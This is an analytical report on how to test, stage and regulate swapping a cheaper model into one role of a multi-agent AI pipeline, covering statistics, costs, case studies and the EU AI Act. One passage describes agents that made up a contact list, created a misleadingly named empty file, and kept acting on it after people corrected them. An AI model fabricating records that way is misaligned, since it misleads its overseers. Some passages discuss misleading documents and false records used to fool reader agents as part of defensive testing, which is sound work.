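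Under Jarmak's rule, which should be adopted before the first run, a run in a multi-agent comparison counts only if its log shows that delegation took place. For this swap, the log should show that the harness started the security sub-agent, that the sub-agent opened the login chapter, and that its report reached the orchestrator. The log should also identify the model that answered, because overrides and fallbacks can change it.

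Leaving out runs without delegation can also distort the result. If the orchestrator can choose whether to delegate, it might read the hardest chapters itself, so the remaining runs would cover mostly easy chapters and make Haiku look better than it is. The company should report the result for all runs, which is what its users would experience, next to the result for runs with delegation.

### How many trials the test needs

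Some failures should almost never happen, such as helping with an openly harmful request. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

> highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 clean trials. Those would cost $840 in a pipeline that costs $0.28 a run, and $4,560 in the new version of the specification check. Costs vary even more across other systems. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports running 7,605 trials of fairly simple agents for $227, or 3 cents each, but estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so 3,000 of those would cost $15,000 to $45,000.

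Small test suites provide very little evidence about rare failures. *MuninAI* uses 18 hand-written cases to test changes to its harness before release. A perfect score on 18 cases is a useful check for gross faults, but the true failure rate could still be about 17%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company runs 300 documents ten times each, it has 3,000 runs, but a document that never causes trouble will pass all ten. In the worst case, those runs count as only 300 trials, and the limit is 1%.

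The old pipeline will have some failures too, so for most purposes the company has to compare two rates. Two choices set the size of that test. The usual ones are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of trials per system is:

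> n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% takes 284 trials of each pipeline. The table shows this case and three others. The top two use the error rates that Wang and Mannby measured in Claude Code when Haiku 4.5 replaced a strong reader's own search. The costs are for running both versions of the specification check.

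| Failure rate before and after | Trials per pipeline | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% and 41.7% | 15 | $59 |
| 0.6% and 11.1% | 76 | $299 |
| 1% and 5% | 284 | $1,119 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | $9,125 |

The most dramatic failures in this field are therefore cheap to find, and a company that tested with the right false records could have found the worst of them. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% costs about 150 times as much, but that rise may matter just as much when the pipeline handles many documents.

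Because of this, it makes sense to start with a few trials and continue only if the result is unclear. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) and a method that weighs the evidence after every trial and stops when it is strong enough. In his experiments with five models, this cut the number of trials by 78%. The method sets its stopping limits in advance, because a tester who checked after every trial and stopped at the first significant difference would get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Early stopping cannot shorten the run of clean trials needed to establish a limit of 0.1%, which takes all 3,000.

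Bhardwaj also compares patterns of behaviour, such as which tools an agent uses and in what order. In one experiment, this detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. The comparison is less useful for a model swap, because Haiku will almost certainly take different steps from Fable, and a test that finds a difference every time doesn't show whether the work got worse.

### Deciding in advance how much worse is acceptable

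The new pipeline may be worse even if a test finds no significant difference. A test with ten documents, for example, would rarely detect a difference even after a bad swap. The company needs evidence that any loss is small, so it must set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss it will accept. The swap passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin.

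Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the new pipeline's miss rate in the test is 2 points higher than the old one's. If the interval around that difference runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the swap passes because the whole interval is below the margin. If it runs from −3 to 7, the result is inconclusive. If both pipelines really miss 10% of flaws, the company needs to test each one on about 565 flawed documents for the swap to have an 80% chance of passing.

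The company should base the margin on the cost of a failure. If 5% of specifications contain a dangerous flaw, missing 5 points more of those flaws causes harm in another 0.25% of all checks. With a saving of $0.90 per check, the company breaks even if each missed flaw costs $360. If a missed flaw costs $5,000, the margin shrinks to 0.36 points, and the test would need about 109,000 flawed documents per pipeline. No company will run a test that large for one sub-agent. It could limit Haiku to documents where a missed flaw does little damage, or accept an unmeasured risk.

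The company also has to write the margin down before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the new model meets. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) made it hard to change their five-point threshold later by saving it, along with four planned comparisons, in a digitally signed file before collecting their main results. Two of the four effects passed the threshold.

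In one of the two that fell short, Goyal and Ray had one small open-weight model answer questions from notes that another had written. Averaged over both directions, the loss was no more than five points. But accuracy rose by 9.9 points in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. A company swaps models in only one direction, so the average can hide the loss it would see. If the security sub-agent keeps notes between jobs, the test should start with notes that Fable wrote, because Haiku would be working from those notes when it goes live.

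### What an average score hides

The best evidence on this comes from upgrades, where a company might expect few problems. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

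| Upgrade | Type of question | Average change in points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
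| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. Even in the comparison with the largest average improvement, 7.3 points in mathematics, the newer model solved 6% of the problems less often. When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between models to see what chance would produce, their method almost always found no reliable changes.

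In the specification check, Haiku might find more flaws than Fable overall but miss unsafe password resets that Fable would have caught. The average would still improve, so the company should break the results down by type of flaw and have someone look at each flaw that the old pipeline caught and the new one missed.

That list is only useful if it comes from repeated runs. Xu and Wu also drew one answer per question from each model, as in an ordinary benchmark. Of the 175 apparent losses in those single answers, 87 were reliable. Another 115 reliable losses did not appear in the single answers. Each system needs at least four runs before even a question that goes from always right to always wrong can reach the 5% significance level. A company can save money by running every document a few times and then repeating only those on which the pipelines seem to differ. The decision should rest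 on the new runs, since the documents were picked because their early results looked unusual.

Repeating a test can shrink an apparent lead. In an example from Jarmak, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035, and the lead on that task had disappeared.

Losses caused by formatting can be easier to repair than others. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under marking that allowed small differences in format. The strict score is the right one for a pipeline if its harness rejects badly formatted reports, because the company then loses the findings in them. But a few lines of code to fix the format might recover nearly all of the loss.

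Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models scored neither very high nor very low, so the shares of reliable gains and losses would probably be lower on routine work. They also tested the models on their own, and tested only upgrades within one company's range. Nobody seems to have measured these gains and losses in the same way for a cheaper model inside a pipeline.

### How two companies tested a new model

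Verint, which sells software for customer service, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a product that answers questions from a set of documents. The product handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe the company's procedure:

1. Select models that pass internal checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and price.
2. Drop any that can't keep to the required output format.
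3. Count how often each remaining model says it can't answer, and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop models that are slower, less correct or much more likely to give no answer.
5. Check the style of the answers, adjust the prompt if necessary, and test again.
6. Choose among the rest by region, features, price and quality.

Eleven models entered the second step, and two were eliminated there because of the format. The company chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work. It was in a lower price tier than the old model, and its estimated share of correct answers on Verint's own test questions was 9.8 percentage points higher (90% interval: 4.2 to 16.2).

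Casey and colleagues do not give the cost of the tests in dollars, but most of it was probably for people's time. Three assessors worked together to grade 146 answers and used the grades to measure how often an AI judge made mistakes. On Verint's own questions, the best judge accepted 37 of 40 correct answers, but also 5 of 14 wrong ones. Casey and colleagues included this error rate in their confidence intervals, so that a few human grades could support comparisons on several hundred questions. Their calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable for every model, which could be false if a new model's wrong answers are more convincing than the old one's.

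Their standard for correctness was stricter than a non-inferiority test. They dropped Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, because they could not be confident that it beat the old one. Its estimated gain on Verint's questions was 0.6 points, with an interval from 4.8 points worse to 6.0 points better, so it would have passed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. A company that requires improvement will reject some cheaper models that are just as good.

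This procedure is a good start for a multi-agent pipeline, but it has large gaps. The product uses one model and one prompt, so the tests check only that model's answer. In a pipeline, the third step would have to score the final report, after the other agents have worked on the replacement model's reply. The test sets also contain no documents written to mislead and no harmful requests. The count of unanswered questions would still be useful in a pipeline, because the danger in the specification check is a reader that too often reports nothing.

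Verint's old prompt worked well on the new models, and attempts to improve it for one of them brought no clear gain. Rewriting prompts did help Tursio, a company that makes a database search tool. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Tursio moved from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.1, its old prompts passed 98% of the tests and rewritten prompts passed all of them. A Tursio query involves 33 model calls on average, so small incompatibilities have many chances to affect the result.

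The score is perfect partly because Tursio revises its prompts until every test passes. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests protect only the current workload, and they added 110 questions drawn from a wider range of use. If the company in the example rewrites Haiku's instructions, it should set aside some documents that nobody looks at during the revision and use them for the final comparison.

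### Too many combinations to test

So far the company has tested one new model in one role. A system with five roles and three possible models for each has 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing them all at 284 trials each would take 69,012 runs and cost about $19,300 at $0.28 a run. The company would have to repeat all the tests when the next model is released.

Changing one role at a time reduces the 243 systems to test to 11, the current one plus two alternatives for each of the five roles. This misses combinations that work unusually well or badly together, such as the strong planner whose plans led to worse code than a small model's. Also testing every change to two roles at once brings the number to 51.

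Alternatively, the company can focus its tests on the roles that decide, read and check, which were the sensitive ones in several of the earlier experiments. Three models across three roles make 27 possible assignments. The other two roles get only a brief check, so the company could miss a problem there.

The more assignments the company tests, the more likely it is that an unacceptable one will pass by luck. If 20 of the 27 assignments are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The company should test its chosen assignment again on fresh documents before trusting the score.

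### Replaying recorded work

Developers can also make each trial cheaper by reusing recorded steps. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, so that a developer can later run some steps live and take the rest from the recording. In a trial of the security sub-agent, the orchestrator's original assignment and the data sub-agent's findings could come from old runs, and only Haiku, the verifier and the orchestrator's last two calls would run live. On the earlier figures, that lowers the cost of a trial from $1.52 to about $0.49.

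Everything that depends on Haiku's report has to run live. If the orchestrator asked Fable a follow-up question in the original run, the recorded question would be about Fable's report, not Haiku's. Chronicle stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it does not detect a change in the order of the same steps. Chawla and Koul built it to test code changes and tried it on six short incidents with simulated models. None of these had loops, retries or several agents passing work to each other, which are the features most likely to cause trouble in a pipeline.

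Tests that replay recorded runs also need a criterion for success. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which covers industrial equipment, advises replaying recorded faults after every model update and judging the result by whether a separate validator accepts it, not by how closely the text matches the old answer. A new model may describe the same fault in different words.

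The company can also write a reply itself instead of using a recorded one. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses this method to steer conversations down chosen paths. A tester could give the verifier a report that leaves out the password-reset flaw and see whether the rest of the pipeline catches the omission. This tests how well the pipeline handles a bad report from the reader, but it can't show how often Haiku would produce one.

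### Releasing the new model in stages

Test documents never match real work exactly, so the last step is a gradual release. At first, Haiku can read each real specification alongside Fable while the manager receives only the old pipeline's report. Haiku's reading costs only about one cent a document. Whenever Fable reports a flaw that Haiku does not, a person can check which model was right. The comparison can't reveal flaws that both models miss, and it doesn't show how the orchestrator and verifier would handle Haiku's reports.

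The company can then send a small share of real work through the new pipeline and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. The early stages give weaker evidence of safety than they seem to. If the company handles 10,000 specifications a month and sends 5% of them to the new pipeline, about 25 of those 500 will contain a dangerous flaw. At the miss rates assumed earlier, 10% for the old reader and 30% for the new one, the swap adds about five missed flaws in the month. To detect the increase, the company has to have Fable or a person reread a sample, or mix in documents with planted flaws.

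A gradual release also offers weak protection against attackers, who may not attack until the new model handles all the work. A first month without incidents is therefore poor evidence of safety.

The company should finish the release well before the old model's shutdown date, while it can still switch back to it. It should also keep the test documents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version, prompts or main document collection changes. For this company, that includes when an alias such as "Haiku" starts to point to a newer model.

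## Whether testing before a swap should be mandatory

Companies can choose whether to run the tests in the previous section, and few of the developers in Kim's study mentioned running any. Fukui argues that multi-agent testing "should be mandatory before substituting cost-optimized models into orchestrated pipelines". The test should use the same arrangement of agents as the live system, and check both how closely the agents read and whether they finish the task.

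Fukui does not say who would enforce mandatory testing, who would run the tests, or what result would rule a model out. The proposal also covers only swaps to cheaper models, although upgrades can cause losses too, as Xu and Wu found with successive GPT models. Fukui wants tests to cover agents' "internal-state coherence" as well as their work, but that part is not ready to become a requirement because nobody has validated the study's measure of internal states.

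The Llama pilots are too small to justify a general rule, and Fukui warns against applying the study's findings to multi-agent systems in general until others replicate them with different models and tasks. The later experiments are better evidence for such a rule.

### The argument from the whole system

The general argument is that a pipeline's results depend on what each agent passes on and how the next one uses it. Replacing a model changes those exchanges, so a company can't infer how the new pipeline will behave from the old pipeline's record and the new model's score when tested alone.

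Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Agents can spread each other's errors, misread each other's messages, or agree with another agent's mistake instead of checking it.

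The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which summarises a second Gradient Institute study, describes a case of this from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them there had never been a list.

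Testing a replacement model alone can reveal some failures like this. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, it would have shown that false records could fool the cheaper reader. For model swaps, the department therefore goes too far in concluding that examining individual agents can't identify such failures and that the analysis has to cover the whole system. A solo test is an inexpensive way to reject bad candidates, but the ones that pass still need a pipeline test. Qwen3-Max had the best safety record of six models working alone and the second worst in pairs.

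Taken literally, the argument would require far more testing than Fukui proposes. Reid and colleagues point out that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent. If every changed system needs fresh evidence, teams would have to retest even after correcting a sentence in the verifier's instructions, and they edit prompts too often to do that. Yet a rule that covered only new models would miss some important changes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, replacing one sentence about approval had a bigger effect than many model swaps do.

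### A company rule, a contract or a law

"Mandatory" can mean that a company forbids its own staff to change a model without testing. A company can adopt such a rule immediately and apply it to changes that no outsider would see, such as a new default model for sub-agents. Badagi and colleagues, at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommend re-evaluating prompts on every model change. They add that a single test at release is not enough, because a cloud provider can update a model without the customer changing anything.

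A company that considers only its own interests will sometimes skip a test that is worth running. Ignoring false alarms, the value of a test is roughly:

> value of test = chance the swap is bad × chance the test detects it × number of tasks × (added harm per task − saving per task)

Suppose one swap in ten is bad, and a bad swap raises the share of specification checks that end in harm from 1% to 5%. The $1,119 test from the previous section has an 80% chance of detecting a bad swap. If each harm costs $500, a bad swap adds $20 of expected harm per check and saves $0.90, for a net loss of $19.10. Over 10,000 checks, the test prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 10,000 × $19.10 = $15,280.

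Now suppose the company pays only a tenth of each loss and its customers pay the rest. A bad swap then costs the company $1.10 per check. The test is worth $880 to the company, less than its price, so the company has no financial reason to run it.

Contracts can deal with part of this problem. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes arrangements where organisations whose agents work together agree on common rules, which could include duties to test or disclose information. A business that buys specification checks from a vendor could also require notice of any model change and a copy of the test results. This would cover swaps made by a supplier, which the buyer's internal rules can't. But the people whose accounts are at risk aren't parties to the contract, and a contract doesn't help when an agent deals with unknown agents on the open internet.

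A law can protect people outside the contract. It could require companies to test before a swap, or it could make them pay the whole loss a swap causes and let them decide how to prevent it. Liability would be more flexible, but it works only if victims can trace the harm to the swap. A customer who loses an account a year later is unlikely to learn that a cheaper model had reviewed the login design.

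### Who should do the testing

Three parties control different parts of a pipeline, though one company may fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude Code and the models that usually run in it.

| Party | What it controls | Duty it could take on |
|---|---|---|
| Company using the pipeline | Roles, instructions, documents and users | Test the whole pipeline on its own kind of work and decide whether any loss is acceptable |
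| Harness maker | Defaults, inheritance, fallbacks and logs | Announce changed defaults, record which model answered, and let customers fix the model in a role |
| Model provider | Model versions, aliases and retirement dates | Keep old versions available long enough for a comparison, and publish solo results on misleading documents and harmful requests |

The main duty to test has to fall on whoever assembles the pipeline, because nobody else has all the parts. A model provider can't test every system its customers build. Daniel Schnurr notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, that a provider with many customers may find it impossible even to monitor how they all use its model.

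If a small firm buys a finished product, the vendor assembles the pipeline and should test it. The vendor can spread the cost over all its customers, but it can't test the instructions and documents that each customer adds.

The other two parties can make a company's test useless. A careful test of Claude Code's Explore sub-agent on Haiku would have been little help in predicting how the pipeline would behave after Anthropic changed the default model. A duty on the company to test therefore needs matching duties on its suppliers, at least to give notice of changes.

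### What the EU AI Act requires after a change

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about changed AI systems, although the rule does not yet apply. It covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment.

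As CERRE explains, a change is a substantial modification if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does one of two things:

- It affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A law requiring pipeline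 tests could face the same problems, since it would also need agreed methods and people able to check the results.

Moving the security sub-agent in the specification check to a cheaper model would probably not trigger the EU rule, even though the swap could expose thousands of customers' accounts, because reviewing software designs is not in itself a high-risk use.

The case is different when a vendor sells a system that ranks job applicants and moves the sub-agent that reads CVs to a cheaper model. CERRE discusses a close parallel, in which the vendor of a hiring system replaces the underlying model with a newer version and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated, and CERRE asks for official guidance on such cases. *Article 96* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires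 the European Commission to provide guidelines on substantial modification.

The Act does not mention sub-agents or require a pipeline test for a model swap. It may still lead to one in practice, because a vendor can hardly tell whether a cheaper CV reader affects the system's accuracy without running the system and measuring the results.

If the customer makes the change and it is a substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. A company that edits one line in a sub-agent's definition file could therefore become legally responsible for a new conformity assessment. The Act does not appear to require the company to tell the original vendor.

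### Systems that depend on one another

The definition works less well when several systems depend on each other. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System C, which monitors patients for deterioration afterwards, uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so System C may miss more emergencies even though it hasn't changed.

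The update to System A followed a plan its vendor had declared in advance, so on its own it probably isn't a substantial modification. The risk comes from the combination, and CERRE says it is unclear where the modification then lies or who is responsible for it.

A pipeline with a single owner avoids some of this confusion, because one company can test all the roles together. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat agentic systems as high-risk when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help bring a whole hiring pipeline under the rules, but it wouldn't settle which changes to the pipeline require a new assessment.

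### Planning for swaps in advance

Because the definition excludes planned changes, a vendor could include a plan for future swaps in its first assessment. The plan might name the roles whose models can change, the tests a replacement must pass and the largest loss allowed. The vendor could then switch models without a full new assessment, as long as the results stayed within those limits.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar approach for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Switching to a cheaper sub-agent could qualify if the plan described the switch and its tests, but a switch outside the plan might need a new submission.

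For model swaps, this is more practical than starting again each time. Its main weakness, as the hospital case shows, is that a plan covering only the changed part can miss harm elsewhere, so a pipeline's plan needs tests that score the final result.

The rules also need to allow gradual release. The AI Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that trying an updated version on some users of a live system could count as deploying the modified system. Real-world tests of high-risk systems have a separate legal route, which requires a registered plan, official oversight and the consent of the people involved. If a company had to complete a full assessment before sending even 5% of its work through the new pipeline, it would lose one of the better ways to find problems early.

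### Objections to a legal duty

The evidence is limited. Most of the experiments used invented tasks, and none measured how often swaps harm people in ordinary business use. They do show that some swaps are dangerous and that the worst ones are easy to detect. That is enough to justify a company rule requiring tests before a swap in roles that read outsiders' documents, but not a law covering every swap in every industry.

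Many swaps are also harmless, and some make a system safer. Minitap gave nearly all of its helper agents a small, cheap model with no measurable loss. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests deliberately mixing models to reduce that risk. A company that has to pay for a long test whenever it changes a model has a reason to keep one model everywhere.

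CERRE also argues that if regulators define substantial modification too broadly under the AI Act, companies may put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. It would leave routine updates outside the definition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes CERRE's paper and would benefit from a narrow definition, though CERRE says its authors work independently. The argument still has force, because a company that delays a swap keeps any faults in the old model.

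Retirement dates create a harder problem, because providers sometimes give only a few months' notice. If the replacement fails its test a week before the old model shuts down, the company has to choose between a worse service and none. A law could let the company use the replacement for a limited time while a person checks the output. The law could also require providers to give longer notice.

Small firms may not be able to afford the tests. In the calculation above, a firm that runs only 100 checks gets about $153 of value from a test that costs $1,119, even if it counts everyone's losses. Requiring the test would waste money unless the possible harm were much larger. A version of this argument appears in the EU amendment, which extends some of the Act's allowances for small businesses to slightly larger ones on the grounds that they face similar administrative burdens. Sharing tests could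 reduce the cost. Badagi and colleagues recommend that an organisation build one set of testing tools for all its AI projects, and a trade association could build one for its members' most common tasks.

A compulsory test may also give false confidence. Reid and colleagues ask what happens if a benchmark misses the critical failures but a company uses the result to justify deployment. They describe multi-agent risk assessment as a young field with no mature standards, and offer a set of tools rather than a fixed procedure. A test written into law could be out of date within a year, and companies might tune their systems to pass it. A law could instead require a company to explain what could go wrong, show how it tested for that, and repeat the work when the system changes, though this would be harder to enforce than a pass mark.

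Finally, safeguards in the running system may be more effective than a test. In Wang and Mannby's small trial of remedies, the false answers stopped when the orchestrator had to read the original record. The department suggests fixed formats for messages between agents, and saved checkpoints that let a long task return to an earlier state. But safeguards can fail, as Minitap's check on typed text usually did. A company that relies on a safeguard instead of a stronger model still needs evidence that the safeguard works with the cheaper model.

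### A duty that depends on the role and the possible harm

Most of these objections are weaker against a rule that requires more testing where a mistake could do more damage. The table gives three examples of what such a rule might require.

| Agent with the new model | What happens if it makes a mistake | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executor that taps buttons in a calendar app | The next screenshot usually shows the mistake, and the harm is small | Record the swap and run a short check for gross faults |
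| Security sub-agent in the specification check | No other agent reads the whole chapter, and strangers could take over accounts | Test the pipeline with planted flaws and misleading documents before release |
| CV reader in a hiring pipeline | Applicants may lose a job without learning why | Run a similar pipeline test, check for bias, and keep records that a regulator can inspect |

The same executor would need a much stricter test if the phone system could also send money. A rule should therefore depend on what the agent can do and who would notice its mistakes, not on the name of its role. The test for any agent that reads text from outsiders should also include documents written to mislead it, even if its role is minor.

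The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also has a rule on substantial modification. According to CERRE, under the Commission's draft guidance the test for a software update is whether it enables new attacks or changes the likelihood of known ones. Switching to a cheaper reader that is fooled more often by false records clearly changes the likelihood of a known attack, even if accuracy on honest documents stays the same. CERRE suggests that guidance on the AI Act borrow this method.

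The amount of new testing can also depend on the change. CERRE notes that the EU's general guide to product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. In a pipeline, that exemption should be narrow, because a new model in one role can affect the others. Still, a company that replaces only the data sub-agent may be able to reuse its earlier test results for logins and payments.

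Small changes can add up, however. A company might move one sub-agent to a cheaper model in January, the verifier in April and the orchestrator in July, with each swap staying within its allowed loss. CERRE suggests that regulators consider a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. The company could keep the test results from its original system and compare the current system's results with them every year. If each of the three swaps had raised the miss rate by four points against a five-point limit, all three would have passed, but the yearly comparison would show a rise of about twelve points.
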